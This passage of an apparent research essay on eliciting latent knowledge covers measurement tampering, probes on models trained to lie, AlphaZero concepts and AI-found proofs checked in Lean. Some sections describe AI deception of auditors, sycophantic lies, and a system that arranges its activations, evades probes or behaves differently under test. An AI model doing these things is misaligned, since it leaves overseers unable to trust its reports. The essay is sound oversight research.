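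Many of ARC's counterexamples to the proposals assume that imitating a human is much simpler and faster than translating. Whether this holds for real networks is an empirical question that researchers have so far studied mainly in language models.

### Withheld labels in language models

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the SmartVault into a set of short computer programs. In each program, a list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, and a protector and a robber each run some code. The program then measures the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness remains and the protector has rewritten the code for shine and printing, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

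The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements are positive but the diamond is gone. A language model learns to predict the measurements, and the researchers then try to turn it into a detector of real diamonds without using the correct labels for untrusted programs. They use those labels only to score the detector and to train a comparison model that shows what score is achievable. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen real diamond above a randomly chosen fake. Random guessing scores 0.5, and always ranking fakes above real diamonds scores 0.

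This is close to a test for a human simulator, because "do all the measurements look good?" fits the trusted data as well as "is the diamond there?" Roger and colleagues found four techniques that beat simple baselines on the vault programs, though their paper contradicts itself on how close these came to the comparison model. One technique uses failed tampering. When a robber fools only one or two measurements, the measurements disagree, and a probe can be trained to recognize the model's activations in such cases. The probe can then be used to detect the same signs when all the measurements agree.

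That probe also did best on a second dataset of stories in which an AI has to earn a profit but may deceive its auditors instead. A probe trained only on trusted cases scored clearly below 0.5 on these stories, so it tended to rate successful deception above real profit. No technique beat the simplest baselines on a third dataset, where the task is to judge whether code that passes its tests is correct. None of the datasets contains an AI trying to evade the detector, and Roger and colleagues expect their techniques to fail seriously in some important cases.

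Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make the errors themselves. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models that answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic mistake when it contains Bob. For example, when a prompt with Bob's name asks whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere, the model answers yes if the city is east of Greenwich. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name, where the labels are correct, and tested them on hard questions with Bob's.

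The best probes had an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 on the same hard questions, and one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The fraction of this gap that the best probes recovered is

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53),

or about three quarters. When the questions were not harder than those in training, the figure was 89%. The choice of layer mattered a great deal. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on late layers sometimes tracked whatever the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as the best one on trusted data, a rule that needs no labels from Bob's contexts. A separate detector, which flags unusual patterns across layers, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The later tests by Johnston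 and colleagues, in which no detector worked on every model and task, suggest that this second result is less dependable.

This design tests whether a probe reports the truth or the model's own output, but nothing in it would lead a probe to copy an overseer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to testing that, with a dataset that separates what is true from what the user expects to hear. In a 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies, in which the model says what the user believes.

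#### The same labels, two meanings

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reduced the problem to a single bit. The prompt gives a language model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model is trained with rewards to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be tracking either. With rivals, they are always opposite, so a probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer must add up to 1.

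For one model that lied to rivals every time, probes trained on allies alone had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth at the final layer. This is the same pattern as the invented 3% in the orbit test. The truth was still recoverable from the same activations, because probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000. Training on both requires correct labels for conversations in which the model lies, which an overseer of a superhuman system might not have. The probes trained on both also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two meanings.

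A further experiment gave one unmodified model different versions of instructions to deceive rivals. Two probes, trained under different versions, both scored 100% on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. An overseer who could check only the allied cases would have had no reason to prefer either probe, which is the ambiguity of Theorem 5.2 in a real network. As in the quirky models, the ambiguity was less severe in earlier layers, where several of the probes trained on allies alone ranked the truth perfectly. But the value is written in the prompt, so the probes may only be reading a stored copy, whereas an orbit predictor would have to infer its dark body.

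Training can also tell the model how reliable its evaluator is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests this with simple sums. A user proposes an answer, and the model earns a reward for agreeing even when the answer is wrong. Each prompt states how easily the evaluator is swayed. After training only with fairly suggestible evaluators, the model was tested with a label for one who cannot be swayed. It agreed with wrong sums 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after the same training without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, and the model learned to use the label in only six of them. The approach is promising because the feedback contains the learnable mistakes of Theorem 5.1, and the label lets the model attribute them to one kind of evaluator. A physicist could try it with a two-body, a three-body and a four-body overseer, and then ask for the answers of an overseer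 who knows everything.

#### Does the test model know the answer?

All these tests need a model that has the knowledge in question, but it is hard to establish that a language model has it. For instance, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. According to *Did you lie?* (2026), which surveys many such test models, open models that do not reason step by step may have learned only which outputs go with which inputs, and this is difficult to rule out. If so, a method that finds no hidden belief in them may be correct.

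A physics test can establish that a model has something to report more firmly than most tests on language models can. A predictor that forecasts the planet's path through a close encounter, from starting positions that were not in its training data, must in some way use the effect of the dark body. The researcher can confirm this by changing the dark body's mass in the simulator and checking that the forecasts adjust once the planet's recorded path reveals the change.

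## What happens when a machine's ideas are new to people?

When a machine has found something new, people have usually been able to check that it works before they could explain why. The explanation has taken anywhere from weeks to years. Experiments that look for Newton's laws in a network cannot show this, because they can only recognise laws that people have already written down. Chess, instrument design and mathematics offer real cases in which a machine found something before people did. In the best of these, people had good reason to trust a claim before they could follow the argument for it, because the claim was stated in terms they already used.

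### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search explores promising lines of play. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that people lack, then tried to teach those concepts to four of the world's best players.

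They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, enough for the stronger one to score about 61% against the weaker, so a concept that explained the difference had probably formed late in training. For each position, the researchers compared the line that the search chose with worse lines that it had considered. Write z_t⁺ for the network's activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z_t⁻ for those after t moves of a worse one. A concept is then a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfies

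v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t.

The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. The method does not require anyone to name the concept in advance. To test it, the researchers also applied it to concepts that people had already labelled. When they strengthened one of these concepts that the method had fitted well in AlphaZero's activations, the program solved more puzzles on that theme, so it was using the concept.

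Many of the unlabelled candidates were useless, since a list of weights can fit one position and mean nothing elsewhere. The researchers kept a concept only if it passed two tests:

- *Teachability.* An early version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time, studied examples of the concept. It then had to improve on new examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.
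- *Novelty.* The researchers tried to rebuild v from patterns in 17,184 positions from human games, and from patterns in as many positions from AlphaZero's games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently gave the closer fit. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

About one candidate in 57 survived. The other 56 were not necessarily beyond human understanding, but the teachability test favours concepts that are easy to pass on. Grandmasters would not have seen any concept that an earlier version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples.

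Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's analysis, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The study gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
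| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the four players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging but weak evidence that they learned the particular concepts. They solved different puzzles before and after studying, and the two sets may have differed in difficulty. All four studied concept puzzles, and none studied random AlphaZero positions instead, so the improvement could also come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues did make that comparison for the student networks, which learned much less from random AlphaZero positions than from examples of a concept.

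The players' comments are better evidence of understanding. In one position, a grandmaster chose the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn weakens the shelter around Black's king, and in one line White can exploit this by giving up its queen for two lesser pieces. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster could explain why provoking the pawn was useful, and their score on this concept rose from 0 to 2 out of 4. Another concept, playing for space while behind in material, did not transfer. One player found AlphaZero's move before studying that concept and missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

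The study came about six years after AlphaZero appeared in 2017. By 2019, chess writers had identified some patterns in the program's play by hand, such as its tendency to advance pawns near the edge of the board. Schut and colleagues suspected that a full account of its concepts might need new language, and they avoided the problem by teaching with examples. A chess player can benefit from an idea without being able to define it, but the SmartVault's owner needs an answer to a question, so a vague sense of how the predictor works would be much less useful.

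### Detectors that work in simulation

Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space-time. The LIGO observatory detects them by sending laser light down two 4-kilometre arms at right angles and comparing the light that comes back. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a computer to search for better layouts. Just ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million arrangements, too many to try one at a time, so the researchers started with a grid full of optical parts, each with adjustable settings. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so a program can find a new layout by adjusting only these settings.

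After about 1.5 million processor hours, the search found at least 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors. The researchers had first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for the same frequencies, so the advantage had to come from the layout. One design, for observing the aftermath of collisions between neutron stars, was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 (4.1³) times the volume of space, so it could observe about 69 times as many collisions.

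These numbers come from Finesse, a simulator physicists already used for such instruments. It calculated each design's sensitivity at 100 frequencies. When the researchers used fewer, the search often produced designs with narrow peaks of sensitivity at the frequencies being checked and poor performance between them. Those designs scored well because the test had gaps, much as a plan for the vault could keep the camera's picture intact and lose the diamond. The original comparison also ignored thermal noise, which is caused by heat in the mirrors' coatings. Some of the best designs turned out to have unacceptable levels of it, and the researchers had to optimise them again with longer distances between mirrors.

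Krenn and colleagues explain three designs in detail. They removed parts that made little difference, then matched what was left to devices that physicists know. Most of the designs they examined use an unusual arrangement of two lasers that feed the arms separately, instead of one laser that feeds both through a beam splitter. The design for supernovae also bounces light between 10-gram mirrors, so that the light's pressure amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. This generalises the optical spring effect, which physicists had already studied in detectors like LIGO.

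The neutron-star design was the least intuitive of the three. The researchers could explain it only after simplifying it, which halved its sensitivity, so people understand a weaker instrument than the one the search found. The researchers put the whole collection in a public "Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo" and hoped that others would find new tricks in the unexplained designs.

The ontology mismatch here is mild. Every design is a list of mirrors, lasers and distances, so an engineer could build one without knowing why it works. The claim that a design is "more sensitive than Voyager" is also in human terms, so physicists could test it first and look for the explanation later.

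### Proofs that a computer can check

Some mathematical discoveries are even easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, such as F(x, y) = (x + y², y). The matrix of this map's partial derivatives has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map has a polynomial inverse, (u, v) → (u − v², v). The conjecture was that a constant, non-zero determinant always guarantees such an inverse. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. To check a counterexample, a mathematician only has to calculate the determinant and find two different inputs with the same output. This proves the conjecture false but doesn't explain why it fails for this map.

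Longer arguments need a proof checker. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify that every step of a proof follows from definitions and axioms, even if no person can understand the argument.

In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT is exponential in n (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). 3-SAT is the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the method without human input, and a Lean version confirms the result. The paper's page is labeled "Human understanding: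 some parts".

The day after OpenAI announced its refutation, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that a problem must have at least 2^131071 variables and clauses before OpenAI's algorithm does anything except try every combination. No computer could store a problem that large, and OpenAI's paper did not state the number. Someone who trusted the Lean proof would have been right about the theorem but could easily have expected faster software.

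#### From "alien craziness" to a lecture

Some machine proofs contain no unfamiliar ideas. When an OpenAI model overturned a long-held conjecture in May 2026, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that it "did not invent something fundamentally new", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a better example of a proof with an unfamiliar idea.

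The conjecture concerns large sets of equations of the form x_i − x_j = b_ij (mod p) in which some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. According to the conjecture, for large enough p, even finding values that satisfy 1% of them is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026 with a Lean certificate. That night, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, described the proof's central construction as "some alien craziness" (Aaronson 2026, *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*). The construction is a code, a redundant way of writing data so that a few random checks can reveal errors. It matched neither of the two codes that specialists would have expected.

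About three weeks later, Moshkovitz gave two talks explaining the proof and described the innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is standard, so an idea that had looked alien could now be described in familiar terms. Reaching this description took several weeks of nearly full-time work, with help from other leading experts, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. Moshkovitz also used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to piece together claims scattered across the paper. An overseer could use an AI interpreter in the same way, but the Lean certificate covers only the theorem, not what another model says about the proof.

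Even the person best placed to judge a proof may accept it before understanding it. In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen studied games in which two players who cannot communicate, but may share entangled particles, answer a referee's questions. If they can't be sure of winning one game, their chance of winning n games at once should fall as n grows. Yuen proved that it falls at least as fast as an inverse power of n. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a proof that it falls exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that this proof is correct because it has reportedly been formalized in Lean, and asks for time to digest it.

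### When people have to check the statement

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but people still have to check that the definitions mean what they think they mean. This is easy for 3-SAT. Szeider compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the intended result and found it correct, although its bound on the running time is weaker than the paper's.

It was much harder for a 2026 result in physics. Yang–Mills theories, which date from 1954 (4 gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026), include the theory of the force that holds quarks together. Physicists calculate with them successfully, but nobody had proved that an exact quantum version exists in four dimensions. OpenAI announced a proof in October. It is 1,147 pages long, according to Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026).

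Five physicists and mathematicians, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, examined the proof before its release. In an early statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the Lean definitions match the standard ones. On 25 November they reported that OpenAI's formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the object it describes is a Yang–Mills theory. They had to write stronger tests, which the construction passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on.

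The Lean proof was valid throughout, but without the experts, physicists might have accepted a true theorem about something slightly different from what OpenAI had announced. The dates below show how far human work lagged behind the machine check. Several come from a Chinese news report by 张 (2026), *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*.

| Result | OpenAI's proof | Lean check | Human understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
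| Unique Games Conjecture | Public on 6 October | Public the same day | First expert talks in the last week of October |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Found on 16 October | 17 October | An outside expert's analysis of the algorithm on 27 October, the day after the announcement |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | Found on 9 September | 16 October | Right theorem confirmed by 25 November, with meetings to explain the proof still to come |

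The Yang–Mills result took longest partly because its statement is the most complicated and partly because the committee withheld the proof while checking it. Other physicists could not start work until the proof was released. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

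A statement can also be true of an equation without being true of the world. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and Quanta Magazine reports that the proof checker Lean has confirmed the result. The proof establishes that the equations allow a singularity, but it doesn't show that water in a pipe can form one, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous and stop applying at the scale of molecules.

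### Unfamiliar steps and unfamiliar statements

The mathematical cases show that people can safely trust a strange idea if it appears only in the middle of a proof. The Unique Games Conjecture is about the difficulty of solving equations and doesn't refer to the new code, so mathematicians could accept the conjecture on the day of release without knowing what the code was. If OpenAI had instead announced that the new code has some useful property, people would have had to learn about the code before they could understand the announcement.

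The question about the vault needs a formal definition before a proof checker can use it, even though "the diamond is in the vault" is plain English. Let s be the predictor's internal state, and let D be a formula that should return 1 when the diamond is in the vault. A computer could confirm that D(s) = 1, but not that D tracks the diamond instead of its picture on camera. D is a translation map, so the proof would be only as trustworthy as the translation. The Yang–Mills committee could tell that a definition was too weak because physicists and mathematicians already had standards for what counts as a Yang–Mills theory, but overseers would have no such standards for a concept that is new to people.

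The set of shared terms can grow, however. Now that specialists understand the new code, they can state and check further claims about it. Mathematics makes this unusually easy, because Lean accepts a new object only if someone defines it completely in terms of existing ones. The code looked odd in October, but its exact definition was available to anyone willing to work through it. But a feature in a network's activations comes with no definition in human terms. Researchers have to infer its meaning from examples, as the grandmasters did, and the same examples can fit more than one meaning.

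People had also asked all of these mathematical questions before a machine answered them. Aaronson reports that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems and released 372 results, a success rate of roughly 9%. These results show a lot about how well machines answer human questions, but very little about what machines might have learned that nobody has thought to ask about. A predictor could have learned a way to rob the vault that involves none of the concepts in the owner's questions.

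Of these cases, only the AlphaZero study started with a machine's own concepts instead of a human question, and it also had the weakest check. A grandmaster's answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. That is reasonable for a program known to play far better than any person, but it would be useless to overseers trying to decide whether to trust a model. A stronger test would have the grandmasters play out the positions against an independent chess program before and after studying the concepts, and compare their results with those of players who had studied random AlphaZero positions.

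## Where does the comparison with physics fail?

The comparison fails mainly because physics is unusually orderly and the people who run the tests already know the answers. Overseers of a superhuman system would also ask about people and institutions, for which nobody has equations, and the system might have reasons to mislead them. The orderliness of physics matters less than it seems to, because networks trained on physics can be much messier than the laws behind their data. Other differences matter more than they seem to, especially the role of values in human categories, which physics experiments hardly address.

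### Physics may be the easy case

Christiano and colleagues think a real mismatch is unlikely to come from an AI using a deeper physics, such as one that describes everything as vibrating strings. If it did, they think people would be unusually well placed to cope. Scientists might keep up with the AI by tracking how the new structures make up the old ones, as they did when they learned that atoms contain nuclei. A suitable preference for simple or fast reporters would also probably pick out the correct translation fairly easily.

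Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches that are too messy to describe as a deeper theory. A model might mix its beliefs about the world with its habits of thinking, use two descriptions of the same familiar thing, or reason directly from many correlations that aren't organized into levels. For example, the SmartVault's predictor might forecast thefts from the guards' shifts, the price of diamonds and a faint hum on a microphone, with nothing in it that stands for a thief. A physics textbook can define an atom in terms of smaller particles, but nobody has worked out how to define "thief" in terms of those correlations. Christiano and colleagues also find it plausible that AI systems will mostly use familiar concepts, but they don't think anyone knows enough to be confident of it.

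Physics experiments can still give researchers some practice at interpreting messy representations, because a network can represent even a simple law in an untidy way. The fluid in *Sparse probes and murky physics* obeys three short equations, yet the region where one of Walrus's features was active could change completely from one time step to the next. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also found that the part of their neutrino model that estimates direction barely uses the physical concepts they had identified in the model. In both cases, though, physicists could check the model's output against known answers, which they could not do for a forecast of what a thief will do.

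### Compact laws

A greyscale picture with a million pixels and 256 shades can take 256^1,000,000 forms. A function that gave each of them its own probability of showing a cat would need a list far longer than the number of atoms in the universe. Networks with only millions of parameters recognise cats well, so the functions that people care about must be very special. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, trace this partly to three properties of physical laws:

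- *Low order.* The energy of a physical system is usually a polynomial of degree 2 to 4 in its variables. For a mass on a spring, the degree is 2.
- *Locality.* Things directly affect only their immediate surroundings.
- *Symmetry.* The same law holds in every place, at every time and in every direction.

Their example is a microphone that records the air pressure at n successive moments. H, the negative logarithm of a recording's probability, corresponds to energy in physics. Without any assumptions, describing H could take infinitely many parameters.

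| Assumption added | Parameters in H | For 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| H has degree 2 | (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 | 501,501 |
| Only neighbouring readings interact | 2n | 2,000 |
| The rule is the same at every moment | 3 | 3 |

The same constraints leave the standard model of particle physics with only 32 parameters. Small parameter counts help a translator a great deal, because someone who expects a law with three parameters can search for it, recognise it and reject most of its rivals.

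Knowledge of people and institutions has less of this structure. People aren't interchangeable the way electrons are. Influence isn't local in space either, since a rumour in one country can ruin a bank in another. Lin and colleagues expect drawings, text and music to be more complicated than simple physical systems, though still far closer to natural data than to random functions. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) treats locality and compositionality, the building of complicated things from simpler parts, as key principles of deep learning in general. Companies have departments and sentences have phrases, so a model of human affairs can probably be compressed, though not necessarily into a formula.

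An AI that described everything in terms of atoms would still have this problem. Christiano and colleagues point out that, besides the laws of physics, such a predictor needs a model of which arrangements of atoms are likely at the start, including the arrangements that make up people. That model would contain all of the predictor's information about human psychology, so it would not be compact.

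*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects to the emphasis on simple polynomials, arguing that the functions worth explaining are those that recognise a dog from pixels. Lin and colleagues partly agree, saying it makes no sense to talk about symmetries or polynomials in a variable whose value is "cat". "The diamond is in the vault" is the same kind of category as "cat".

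Compactness also helps less within physics than the table suggests. Lin and colleagues warn that if some variables of a simple system are missing from the data, the remaining variables generally have a complicated distribution. They add that a trained network's weights may not reveal a simple law even when one exists. Researchers who want a harder test can therefore keep the simple law and hide some of the variables.

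### A known target

Most of the successful physics experiments looked for something researchers could already describe. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) argues that this bias is general in research on neural networks. A probe needs labels, and a comparison between two sets of activations needs someone to choose the sets. Even methods that work without labels are usually counted as successful when people can name what they find. The familiar concepts that researchers keep finding may therefore be due more to how they search than to what the models represent.

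Pierucci and colleagues write M for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately interpret. The remainder, X = M \ H, contains what they call xeno-representations. A test on known physics is designed to find members of H. They also prove that the possible distinctions among a model's states outnumber the descriptions that anyone could write down, but the proof provides little information about X, because nearly all of those distinctions are arbitrary divisions that no network uses. They agree that only experiments can show whether X has any members.

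Their answer to the bias is that researchers can locate and test a representation before they understand it. A good candidate for X meets three conditions:

- The same structure turns up reliably across a defined range of inputs.
- Changing it has a reproducible effect on the model's computation or behaviour.
- Attempts to describe it in words give weak or shifting results, although the structure itself is stable.

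Biologists already do something similar with animals. A network called TweetyBERT learns the notes, syllables and phrases of canary song from recordings, without human labels or any knowledge of what a phrase means to the canary. An overseer could likewise monitor an unnamed feature and investigate when it behaves unusually, but this would not tell the SmartVault's owner where the diamond is.

Researchers could also reduce the bias in physics by having one team invent a law and train a network on it, and another team try to translate the network without knowing the law. This would be a fair test of blind translation. But because the law would be a human invention, the test could not show how well the translators would handle a concept that no person could have come up with.

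### Facts that leave no visible trace

Two physicists who disagree about where a planet will be next month can wait and look. Observation doesn't settle every question, even in physics. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev et al., 2026) notes that ancient and medieval theories of optics described refraction with some accuracy while being wrong about how vision works. But physicists can usually design another measurement, while the owner of the vault may have only the sensors that the thief has tampered with.

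Some facts affect the data so little that the predictor would not represent them either. In the data that Vafa and colleagues used, a planet's own mass barely affects its path, so representing it would do little to improve a network's forecasts. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) concerns facts that do affect the forecasts. In one example from ARC's report, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. To forecast the rip, a predictor has to keep track of the screen, while a person who watches the earlier video sees nothing wrong. After training on cases like this, the predictor might also track a screen that never rips, and then no later video would show the owner whether the predictor was right.

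A simulation can reproduce this situation, because the researcher can hide an object from the overseer and still know exactly where it is. Simulated physics is therefore closer to oversight than real physics is. Some difference remains, because the researcher can only simulate kinds of hidden fact that somebody has thought of. Counterfactuals, such as whether a guard would have accepted a bribe that nobody offered, are also harder to simulate.

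### Categories that carry values

An agent that wants to make diamonds and then learns nuclear physics has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Physicists could measure everything about the atom and still not know whether a diamond made of it is the kind the agent was supposed to make.

Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, with smaller frontal cortexes. Suppose they can also plan and feel empathy but cannot use recursive language, and that nobody disputes these facts. Someone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities still has to draw the line somewhere, and where they draw it implies how much we should care about chimpanzees. A translation map for "person" would therefore contain a moral judgement,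 even if its designers thought of it as a technical tool.

The same physical change can matter for one thing and not for another. Suppose a plan replaces an object with its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. A diamond would be unharmed, but a dog with healthy organs would starve because its mirrored body could not use ordinary food. If people who didn't know about mirror-image molecules labeled thousands of dogs as healthy or ill, their labels might give a translator no reason to treat the mirrored dog differently from a dog that had turned around.

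The most practical reply is to separate the unclear cases from the rest. Arbital suggests treating the formal part of the problem separately, for example by asking how an agent should redefine carbon if carbon had only one isotope, and how it could identify edge cases and ask people about them. A reporter could answer "unclear" when a category breaks down, and a planner could stick to plans that get a clear yes. Christiano and colleagues similarly concentrate on thieves who swap the diamond for a fake and run, and treat a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years as a much less central case. This reply works when people would recognise a case as strange, so it does not help with the mirrored dog, which looks normal.

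Alignment researchers have posed this difficulty as a puzzle. Suppose a method learns from cases that people can label, never gives a yes when the correct answer is no, and always answers at least one new case. Its users could add that case to the training data and run the method again. By repeating this, they would eventually get answers to every question, including questions that depend on values, even though the original labels contained no information about values. At least one of the assumptions must therefore be false. The obvious candidate is that the method never gives a wrong yes. If each round is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a hundred rounds are all right only 37% of the time. Known physics gives researchers little practice at deciding when to stop extending a method to new cases, because a correct law fitted to nearby planets also holds for distant ones.

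### Nothing to hide

An orbit predictor is trained to forecast positions, and hiding what it represents would not improve its forecasts. A superhuman system, however, might have its own goals, know that overseers are reading its activations, and arrange those activations to mislead them.

This difference does not affect the central ambiguity of ELK. Training can produce a human simulator even if the predictor has no goals, because the dishonest part is the reporter. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues also does not assume that the AI wants to deceive anyone. Physics is therefore a reasonable place to study dishonesty that does not depend on an intent to deceive.

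Translation also matters if the predictor does have goals. Christiano became interested in ontology identification through the more ominous case, in which training produces a competent agent with its own aims. Teaching people everything the agent knows might not be enough for them to judge its plans. If the agent's goal is simple only in the terms of its own model, people who had that model could still fail to see that a plan was dangerous. ARC's rough hope for such cases includes applying ELK again to the agent that training produced. An orbit predictor provides no way to test that hope.

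Researchers could add a crude form of concealment by training a predictor to forecast the effects of a dark body while penalising it whenever a probe can read the body's position. The predictor would have to keep the information in a form that this probe misses, and the researchers could then see whether other methods find it. That would be useful, but the network would only be trained to evade a probe that its designers had chosen. Concealment would be much harder to detect in a system that understood the whole range of methods, or behaved differently when it recognised a test.

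### Small networks

The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues has 109 million parameters and Walrus has 1.3 billion. Many of the other networks in physics experiments are far smaller, and results from them may not carry over to larger ones. *PhysSAE* found features that follow shocks and moving fronts in networks trained to solve particular equations, and removing a feature changed the solution where its concept applied. The study of Walrus, which trained on nineteen kinds of simulation, found no such tidy correspondence between features and concepts. The smaller networks also had the equations built into their training, so this contrast can't be attributed to size alone.

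Vafa and colleagues trained networks on sequences of moves along a line and tested whether the networks treat two sequences alike if both end at the same position. The networks did well on a line with two positions, but even on these toy problems they did worse as the number of positions rose to five.

Size is the easiest of these differences to reduce, since a simulator can supply as much data as a larger network needs. But a larger network trained to predict orbits would still learn only about orbits. Researchers would also have to broaden the training to test whether translation still works in a model with many kinds of knowledge.

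### Should failure count for more than success?

Most of these differences make physics easier than the real problem, which suggests that failure on physics is stronger evidence against a method than success is for it. A method that cannot translate a known law seems unlikely to work on a superhuman system, but one that can might still fail on the harder problem.

Christiano and colleagues reason this way about their simplified predictors. They find it hard to see why a reporter that works for realistic, messy predictors would have to fail on a tidy one, and they expect mess to make honesty harder if anything. They allow that mess could change the model size at which a method starts to fail. A method that works on tidy predictors with up to a billion parameters might work on messy ones with up to a trillion, because most of the messy model's parameters would not describe a unified picture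 of the world.

The weak point of the argument is that a method may fail on physics for reasons peculiar to physics:

- *Continuous quantities.* The orbit network had to learn which bins of position are neighbours. When Liu and colleagues plotted what it had learned, points from a circular orbit fell into four blurred clouds. Words do not lie along a line in this way, so a language model does not face quite the same task.
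- *Tools designed for other data.* Researchers developed sparse autoencoders mainly on language and images. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) points out that in a model of fluids the features have to capture continuous change instead of separate concepts.
- *Symmetry.* Matching two representations by their shape fails on a disc of oscillator states but can work on text, which is less symmetrical.

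The compactness of physical laws can also make a method fail. One proposal in ARC's report penalises reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor and would produce nonsense with another, while a human simulator needs only the video and works with any predictor that stores video in the same way. The human simulator can escape the penalty by memorising its original predictor and giving nonsense answers when paired with any other. This takes far less space if the predictor applies the same short laws to every atom than if it is sprawling, so the proposal could fail on simulated physics and still work on a messier model.

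A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 20% of proposed methods would work on a superhuman system, and 90% of those pass a physics test, compared with 60% of the others. Now suppose instead that some peculiarity of physics causes a third of the would-be passes in each group to fail.

| | Pass rate, methods that would work | Pass rate, other methods | Chance that a method works if it passes | Chance that it works if it fails |
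|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures peculiar to physics | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| A third of passes lost to peculiarities | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |

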